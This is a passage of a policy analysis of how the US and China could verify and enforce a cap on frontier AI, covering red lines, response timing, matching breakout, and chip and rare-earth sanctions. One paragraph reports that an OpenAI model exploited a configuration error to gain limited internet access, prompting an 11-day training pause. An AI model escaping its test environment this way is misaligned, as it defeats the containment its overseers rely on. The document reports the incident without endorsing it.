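Daley thinks that solving one verification problem can make another worse. More detailed records give the other side more assurance, but may reveal valuable secrets. Hiding the sensitive details leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspection. AI tools that help inspectors find violations also help them work out things they were never supposed to learn. A state that expects a lasting lead has little reason to accept any of this, since warning its rivals would weaken its advantage.

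The two governments are far from such an arrangement. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September 2026 include no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes.

Doubt also makes responding less worthwhile. In the main example of the previous section, the responder knew that a breach had occurred and would accept a war risk of up to 5.5%. Suppose instead that it sees a 5% chance of a breach in any given year. Its intelligence service raises an alarm in 90% of the years with a breach, but also in 10% of the years without one. Real breaches cause an alarm in 4.5% of all years and false alarms occur in 9.5%, so the chance that an alarm is correct is only 32%. The expected benefit of responding shrinks in proportion, and the highest acceptable war risk drops to about 1.4%.

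If a second, independent source of the same quality also reports a breach, the chance that it is real rises to 81%, and the acceptable war risk recovers to about 4.4%. Finding a second source takes time, though, and these figures leave out the harm of attacking a rival that had kept its promise.

### Why red lines for AI are hard to draw

Anyone with a map could check whether a radar stood near a border. Roberts points out that later treaties drew much fuzzier lines, especially for biological weapons, where states may do defensive but not offensive research and the equipment is often in private hands. AI resembles biology in this respect. Because a model's abilities tend to advance together, MIRI concludes that a red line around dangerous research ability would have to be broad. It would then cover much development that MAIM is meant to allow.

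A line at the start of an intelligence recursion is narrower, but MIRI considers that about the last point at which a rival could react. Once AI systems can do AI research unaided, permitted work such as autonomous software development may be only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

Salami slicing, or moving past a limit in small steps, makes the line even harder to police. A laboratory where AI systems run 60% of the experiments without human approval could raise that share by five percentage points every three months. No single increase would look like grounds for sabotage, and satellite images would show the same buildings throughout, but after two years AI systems would run every experiment without human approval.

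Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies four problems with observing a rival's AI progress. The first is that the things easiest to monitor (chips, computing power and data centers) are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with far less infrastructure than leading American models required. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms, and senior American officials said they were surprised. This is less of a problem for a compute ceiling, which limits computing itself, although the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved.

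Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too quickly for spies to report and governments to react. Third, the work is spread across many companies and sites, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. He thinks China currently has the easier job, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a lot by publishing their models.

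The last problem he raises is that spying can itself cause a confrontation. The access needed to measure a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods. The rival also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress, to avoid sabotage.

These problems can lead to both false alarms and missed breaches. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or American agencies might miss a new model design and fail to respond. Arnold worries that each side, knowing how easily the other could misread it, would feel pressure to attack first.

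### The case for a usable red line

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden advances would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That seems right, but it doesn't make the threats any easier to carry out correctly.

Their reply on red lines is stronger. They think a huge fleet of AIs engineering its successors would clearly warrant disruption, and they say most projections put superintelligence months to years after such a recursion, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. If that proved wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

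They argue that a red line can be vague, since laws often use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) would not work, but expect regular talks to make a vague line clearer over time. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

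The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because "reasonable" works in a contract only if a court can eventually decide what it meant, and no court could settle such a dispute between Washington and Beijing. A vague line may still make a cautious government stay well short of it, but it also lets a bolder one argue that it never crossed the line and gives the responder's allies a reason to stay out of the dispute.

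Whether a recursion makes a good red line depends largely on how suddenly it starts. If a laboratory switched from human researchers to AI ones over a few weeks, rivals might see an abrupt change in its hiring, computing use or pace of releases. If AI took over the work gradually, outsiders would need to know how much people still decided, and the best evidence of that would be inside the laboratory. The months that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on also begin when the recursion does, but a rival can use only those left after it finds out.

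Governments have been slow to assess foreign AI even when it is public. Remler (2026) found in *Red Lines* that by June the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. They appeared weeks or months after the models' release, even though the technical analysis was already complete. Classified assessments may well be faster, but a project that broke a cap in secret would take longer to examine than these models, many of which anyone could download. Remler recommends publishing assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. This would be useful practice for enforcing a cap, but it would not cover models that a developer never releases.

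### The timing condition

A response can stop a breach only if

detection time + attribution time + decision time + time to take effect < time until the breach pays off

with everything measured from the start of the breach. Attribution here means establishing who is responsible for the project. This is usually easier than tracing a cyberattack, because data centers have owners and addresses, but it could take a while if a company rented computing power abroad under another name.

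Suppose a breach would start to benefit the rival after six months. Detection takes two months, attribution takes no extra time because the data center is on the rival's soil, and the government needs one month to decide. Sabotage would work within a month of the decision, while a chip cutoff would take a year to have an effect because the project already has the chips it needs.

| Response | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Taking effect | Total | Within six months? |
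|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 2 months | 0 | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | Yes |
| Chip cutoff | 2 months | 0 | 1 month | 12 months | 15 months | No |

The cutoff might still punish the rival, unless the breach had already given it a lead that made the punishment irrelevant. Sabotage could be delayed by two months and still come in time. If officials spent three more months arguing over the evidence, it would come in the seventh month, too late to stop anything. Reagan's advisers had been arguing over their evidence for five years.

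Stopping a project before it is complete doesn't undo the progress it has already made. If a recursion speeds up research tenfold, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, four months produce as much progress as 40 months at the old pace. Sabotage could then halt further work, but the laboratory's staff would keep what they had learned, and perhaps copies of the models too. The deadline for responding should therefore be set by the first gain that the responder could not tolerate, which may come well before the project is complete.

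Prohibiting an earlier step gives the responder more time. Suppose the cap also prohibits building the unusually large data center that the forbidden training run needs, which takes 18 months. The responder then has 24 months from the start of construction, and even the chip cutoff would take effect with nine months left. Allowing some large data centers for legitimate uses would preserve more of AI's benefits but produce more false alarms.

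A government planning a breach can make the same calculation. If the cap allows it to buy the chips, build the data center and train its staff, it can finish this slow work legally and breach the cap only at the end. If that leaves only three months between the breach and its benefits, sabotage that takes four months would also come too late.

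## Matching breakout: answering a breach by abandoning the cap

The injured state can make the same legal preparations and use them in a matching breakout. Its government declares that the breach has released it from its promise. Its laboratories restart the projects they had held back, moving chips from permitted work to larger training runs, and then try to catch up. The declaration takes a day and the restart perhaps a few weeks, but catching up could take years and may be impossible.

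### Why rivals would believe it

Most responses require the responder to do something it would rather avoid, but a state that finds its rival racing will usually want to race too, whether or not it threatened to. The models it builds are also useful in themselves, so the direct cost C in the earlier condition for responding, s·H > C + e·W, can be negative. If the new models are worth 10 units more than they cost, and resuming work adds no risk of war, a matching breakout is worthwhile even when s, the chance of canceling the breacher's lead, is zero.

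Even opponents of racing accept much of this logic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it disastrous. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, with illustrative payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0), but better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same (10 rather than 2).

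Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma instead, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. They write out that view as a set of payoffs and then revise it to reflect their own objections:

| Game | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
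| Prisoner's dilemma after the objections | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In every row, a state does better to race if its rival is racing. The games differ on whether it would want to breach the cap while its rival kept it. In the trust dilemma, it would breach only if it feared that its rival already had. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a treaty would need little enforcement and that verification could be far from perfect. On their numbers, a state should keep the cap if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is keeping it. In the earlier detection example, two independent alarms left a 19% chance that no breach had occurred, so the state should still keep the cap.

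In the prisoner's dilemma, deterrence has to come from the threat of a matching breakout. Suppose the game repeats every year and the responder answers a breach by racing forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. The breacher gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It will keep the cap if it values each year at more than half as much as the one before. If the responder takes two years to start racing, the breacher gains for two years instead of one, and the threshold rises to about 71%.

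If mutual racing is worth only 1, as in the third row, the one-year figure falls to a third. The threat therefore deters better when both sides think racing is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on more than the ranking of their payoffs, so these percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Farrell and Maskin's objection to threats of retaliation is that the responder will be tempted to forgive the breach. That temptation is weaker once a matching breakout is well under way. Neither side can forget how it built its new models, so the most they can agree on is a higher cap. The breacher would have to ask for forgiveness early, before the responder's own work had advanced very far.

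### The case for racing

A government won't fear the end of the cap if it thinks it would win the race that follows. The argument for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, starts from four assumptions: AI that matches people at every cognitive task is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Advocates add that delay would postpone the large benefits they expect from such AI, including cures for diseases. Slowing down may not make AI much safer either, because safety researchers need to study advanced models and may also need to use them in their work.

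The AI company Anthropic makes a related political argument, that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for its use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors slowing down within limits. In an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

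Advocates of matching a breach can accept that doing so is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It will still build one if it sees a 20% chance that China will do so if America holds back, and regards that outcome as equally bad. A confirmed Chinese breach would presumably raise that 20% figure considerably.

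Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing raises several independent risks of catastrophe, and that the winner may not gain complete dominance. Their revised payoffs therefore give only 1 to each side in a mutual race and only 3 to a lone racer. But in that game racing still does at least as well as holding back, whatever the rival does, so even the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Their case against racing also depends on the claim that a state's choice influences its rival's. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too, whereas deterrence and offers of cooperation could dissuade it.

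This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is less useful to a state whose rival has already started one. The two take no position on how to respond to an opponent that is certain to race regardless. A breach comes close to that situation, though the breacher might still stop under pressure.

### The lead that remains

A matching breakout leaves the breacher's models and data centers untouched, so how well it deters depends on the responder's chance of catching up in time. The following example uses the earlier figures for the value of a breach (G = 100, K = 10 and d = 0.8) and assumes that the breacher fully believes the threat. If the responder has a 30% chance of catching up, the breacher would have to lose more than 82.5 units from the end of the cap to be deterred. If the responder were certain to catch up, a loss above 12.5 units would be enough.

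The chance of catching up depends on how AI progresses. Katzke and Futerman point out that if it improves gradually, other states can build their own systems and stay roughly level. Only a very rapid leap would give the first state a decisive military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise suspect that dominance would require a lead of many steps in capability. They add that returns to computing power and data may be diminishing, which would make it easier to catch up than to push ahead. A matching breakout therefore works best when the breach would give only a modest lead, and worst in the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, where a head start of a few months could keep growing.

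Today's gap between American and Chinese models gives some idea of how far one side might lead the other. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

CAISI, the US government's testing center for AI, gets similar results. In April, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models (CAISI, 2026). It then found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and as capable in cybersecurity as one from four months earlier (CAISI, 2026). The center's spring report had described the gap as widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

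Some observers thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was about to close. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 had shaken estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. But government testers placed the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the best recent models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By mid-September, Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

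Bloomberg Intelligence offered the smallest estimate in October, when it found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). A 3% difference on one test can't be converted into months, and it can hide a larger difference on harder tasks. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese laboratories lost access to rented chips. Overall, the evidence seems to support a gap of six to nine months.

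The gap on the day of a breach could be quite different. If both countries had kept to the same cap for a few years, China would have had time to reach it, eliminating the American lead in finished models. The lead in computing power would probably remain. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, partly because of export controls. It cites an estimate that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind.

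The United States therefore has both the means and the will to carry out a threat to match a Chinese breach. China would be just as willing to match an American breach, but it has much less computing power and might never catch up on its own. That gives Beijing more reason to consider other responses.

### Staying ready to resume

How long a matching breakout takes depends on what the responder kept during the years of restraint, most of all its chips. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and the breacher has trained a model with ten times that many. With 100,000 of the chips in the report's first example, the responder would need about 290 days to match that training. With a million, it would need 29 days. The chips can run permitted AI services until a breach, then switch to training. Laboratories could also store models trained to just below the limit and resume training them after a breach.

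Skilled staff are harder to keep in reserve. Qian observes that Chinese laboratories struggle to attract researchers from the United States, partly because they are short of computing power to try new ideas and the work is less exciting. A laboratory that had to stay below a cap might lose its best people for similar reasons. Permitted research on safety or model efficiency would let some of them maintain their skills.

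A recent pause at OpenAI suggests how quickly work can resume when everything is still in place. In September 2026, the company stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It tightened its network restrictions and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. It then restarted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on October 1. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

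OpenAI had kept its chips and staff throughout and expected to resume. A laboratory that had spent three years under a cap would need longer to restart. OpenAI also did not disclose its restart until October 23, three weeks after training resumed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Readiness of this kind strengthens the threat, but a state that can resume forbidden training within 11 days of a rival's breach can breach the cap itself just as fast. If both sides are this well prepared, each has very little warning of a breach by the other. The parties could agree that any chips beyond a certain number must run only permitted services under joint monitoring, so that switching them to training would at least be visible.

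### Copying the leader

A responder that can't train an equivalent model in time might steal the breacher's model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies currently can't prevent a capable state from doing this. They place the companies at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, and think reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. If they are right, a breacher will find it hard to keep a huge lead.

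Theft has limits as a way of catching up, however. The thief needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. It also gets the model only as it was on the day of the theft, so it falls behind again if the breacher is advancing quickly. Arnold thought that American laboratories were easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so theft may work better for China answering an American breach than for the United States answering a Chinese one.

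Distillation, a milder form of copying, is already common. A developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own to imitate the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and three American security agencies made a similar accusation in September. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as four times as many chips would.

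Distillation would help much less after a secret breach, because it requires access to the stronger model, which the breacher would have every reason to keep in-house. Models that anyone can download would also help much less. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI, but nobody would publish a model that proved a breach. China would therefore be less able to match an American project that secretly broke the cap than its present ability to keep up suggests.

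### What a second racer adds to the danger

A successful matching breakout leaves two states building the systems that the cap was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman identify two dangers in such a race besides the preventive attacks on which MAIM relies. Competitors in a hurry may lose control of what they build, and even a system that stays under control could give the few people who run it enormous power over their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

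Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study models at each capability level before more powerful ones replace them.

These dangers could make even this threat hard to believe. Suppose the responder values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a catastrophe at zero. If it holds back, the breacher races alone with a 10% risk of catastrophe, which gives the responder 18 on average. If it joins with a 30% chance of winning, it can expect an average of 44 if there is no catastrophe. Joining is worthwhile unless it raises the total risk of catastrophe above 59%. But if the responder's chance of winning is only 5%, that limit falls to 25%. A responder that is far behind and takes the dangers seriously might therefore do better to let the breacher race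 alone, and the breacher may realize this.

### The INF Treaty

The United States has previously abandoned an arms control agreement in response to a breach. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. In July 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile. The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years and tried to persuade Russia to comply before withdrawing.

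President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would pull out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and America's NATO allies endorsed the accusation that Russia had violated it that December. In February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. It withdrew on August 2.

Sixteen days later, the Pentagon test-fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a launcher on land. It could do this so quickly because the Navy had used Tomahawks for decades. Congress had also funded research on a new ground-launched missile in 2017, which the treaty permitted as long as nobody flew one. But the Army did not deploy a launcher for such missiles overseas until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines.

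Withdrawal failed to enforce the treaty. Russia kept its missiles, and in November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025, it dropped its moratorium on deploying such missiles, which it claimed to have observed since the treaty ended. The United States did gain the freedom to deploy them against China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many of its own. Trump had given this as one of his reasons for leaving, so even full Russian compliance might not have kept the United States in the treaty.

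Washington could safely wait for years in its dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Under an AI cap, even a six-month notice period could be too long, because six months is close to the gap that now separates Chinese models from American ones. A cap would therefore have to let an injured state suspend its obligations as soon as it had established a breach.

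## Sanctions and export cutoffs

A state that declines to race, or is too far behind to catch up, can try to slow the breacher by cutting off what its project needs. A few companies in a few countries supply nearly all advanced AI hardware, so those countries' governments could cut off the supply without attacking anyone. But a project that is about to break a cap usually has its chips already, and the United States has withheld the best chips from China for four years even though there is no cap to enforce.

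### What a government could cut off

The times in this table are rough estimates for a project that already has the chips it needs.

| Supply | Who controls it | How soon a cutoff would slow the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States, with Taiwan and South Korea | A year or more |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan and United States | Several years |
| Parts and servicing for that equipment | The same three countries | A year or more, though chip factories would suffer within months |
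| Cloud computing | United States and the countries that host data centers | Days if the project rents its chips, otherwise never |
| Access to AI models | American companies | Days, but only slightly |
| Finance | United States and its allies | Months for a private company, perhaps never for a state project |

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean companies make most of their memory. If sales stopped, the chips already in a data center would keep working. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in processors and their memory interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 Nvidia chips 220 times. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, a training run that took 29 days before the cutoff would take 32 days a year later. A cutoff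 would do more harm to a project that had to keep expanding, as an intelligence recursion might.

Chipmaking equipment matters over a longer period. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and it has never delivered one to China. In *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that equipment gives the United States more lasting leverage than chips because it determines what China can produce for years. Withdrawing parts and maintenance engineers would affect Chinese factories sooner, but a laboratory with full data centers would not be affected until it needed more chips.

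Cloud computing is the easiest supply to cut off, since a provider can close an account in minutes and the customer keeps no hardware. Cutting it off would do little against a government that breaks a cap in secret, because such a government is unlikely to run the forbidden project in someone else's data center.

Losing access to American models would hurt ordinary Chinese businesses more than a laboratory that had just built a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse service to users in China. Financial sanctions can be quick and very large, but Russia went on fighting after the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A government that owns its data centers could also keep running them under sanctions, because it can pay for staff and electricity in its own currency.

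### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the administration tightened the rules to cover those chips, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* recounts. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

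In April 2025, the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the limits for China, then allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. A January 2026 rule limited shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the rule also required testing in the United States, where the chips incurred a 25% tariff.

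Far fewer chips reached China than these decisions suggest. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to congressional data in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). By May, no H200s had arrived. The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

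Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter ending October 25, then announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. By then, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. Nvidia may have sold most of them in other quarters, or the estimate may be too high.

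Chinese companies also rented chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers serving them multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 requires data centers anywhere to obtain a license before giving a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in the report's first example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

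The US government was slow to restrict remote access to advanced chips. A rule from October 2023 barred exporting them to other countries "for" Chinese companies, but left unclear whether this covered rented computing. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this history and points to signs of a split within the government over the new rule. Officials who wanted to cut off cloud access soon after a breach would have to settle the legal questions in advance.

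### Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese chips

Even a complete cutoff would leave China with a lot of computing power. At the same assumed speed, 10,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could do it in five days, if China had the data centers and electricity to run them together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Washington has no practical way to recall the chips. But the same chips would need about 16 months to reach a cap of 10^28 operations, so export controls do more to support a high cap than a low one.

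Smugglers bring in more chips, but nobody knows how many. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More recent evidence is indirect. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that the controls have made chips scarce but not unobtainable. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwells.

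Enforcement against smuggling takes time too. On November 23, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, along with a local subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. Authorities had spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

Chinese chips do not yet match the H200, but Beijing wants companies to use them wherever they can. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should favor Chinese chips for running finished models. Beijing is limiting imports that Washington permits, giving up computing power now to become less vulnerable to a cutoff later. Even so, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro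 5500 cards, which export rules still allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

### How existing controls weaken the threat

Orders like that one matter because a country can only threaten to end trade that still exists. In the earlier game, a breach would gain 100 units and take 10 to attempt, and the responder has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the responder always retaliates after detecting a breach but can't stop the project, the retaliation must take more than 112.5 units from the breacher to deter it. Suppose full access to American AI hardware and cloud services is worth 150 units to China. Threatening to end that access would then be enough, but if existing controls already withhold three fifths of its value, only 60 units remain and the threat fails.

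The United States could restore the threat of an export cutoff by relaxing its controls for as long as China complied with the cap. But China would keep every chip it had bought, so sales that gave Washington more leverage would also make a breach easier. Rented computing avoids this problem, as would chips that need renewed licenses to keep working. The November rule may therefore have used up some of the best leverage for a future cap.

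The rule can still make sense, because no cap exists and a government that doubts there will ever be one has good reason to slow its rival now. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends ensuring that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development.

The remaining threats are at least cheap to carry out. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. As long as demand exceeds supply, China has reason to believe that Washington would accept the commercial cost of a cutoff, though not necessarily the cost of China's response.

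### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and industrial motors. According to the International Energy Agency, China mined about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors.

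In August 2023, China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, which many observers took as a reply to American chip controls. In December 2024, after Washington widened those controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs sharply, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Manufacturers ran short of rare-earth magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days. In May, the two governments cut tariffs that had passed 100% on both sides. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restrictions in early July, after Beijing had agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to allow H20 chip sales again was part of the same bargain.

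The second round began that September, when Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In October, China announced that even foreign-made goods would need a license if they contained small amounts of its rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from November 1. Before either measure took full effect, he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States suspended the blacklist extension, dropped the threatened tariff and halved an existing one.

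Both sides gave way, but Washington's concession was more surprising because American officials had long insisted that export controls protected national security and were not open to bargaining. After 2025, Beijing had reason to think that enough economic pressure could make Washington bargain over them, which makes an American promise to maintain a chip cutoff less believable.

The truce is still in force. On November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension of its October controls until January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later, the new American cloud rule gave China a reason to reconsider. Beijing threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way," as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

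China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on November 27. Business Standard's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026) pointed out that this would have hurt the United States without any new restrictions. Instead, China extended the suspension to January 27. It may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule after the 90 days are up, or it may value the truce more than the rented chips. Either way, China's success in 2025 did not deter Washington from issuing the rule.

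### What Beijing could cut off after an American breach

If an American laboratory broke the cap, China could not withhold advanced AI chips, because it doesn't supply them. A mineral ban would hit carmakers and weapons manufacturers within weeks or months, while the laboratory's data centers kept running. China could slow construction of new data centers by restricting batteries and electrical equipment, but this would matter little to a project already equipped. China's sanctions would therefore mostly punish the breach rather than stop it, and most of the harm would fall on people who had nothing to do with it.

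China still has good reason to consider this response. It earns little from the minerals compared with the damage that withholding them can do abroad, and a ban carries less risk of war than sabotage or a missile strike. If China kept the ban in place until the laboratory stopped, the harm to other industries could also put pressure on the White House. To reduce US exposure, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy a stake in MP Materials, which operates the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep much of its leverage for the rest of the decade.

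### Whether sanctions change behavior

A cutoff that cannot physically stop a project may still persuade its owner to end it. In that case, s in the responder's condition, s·H > C + e·W, is the chance that economic pressure changes the breacher's mind. Past sanctions give some idea of how large that chance is.

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. It counts 34% of 204 episodes since the First World War as at least partly successful. The success rate was 51% when the government imposing sanctions wanted a modest policy change, about 30% when it wanted a major one and 21% when it wanted to end a military adventure.

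Robert Pape challenged an earlier edition of the study in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He accepted only five of its 40 reported successes, or about 4% of all 115 cases. Of the other 35, he thought force had settled 18, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the demanded concession, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and considered three too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could succeed alone, whereas the study had asked whether they contributed to a result alongside other pressure.

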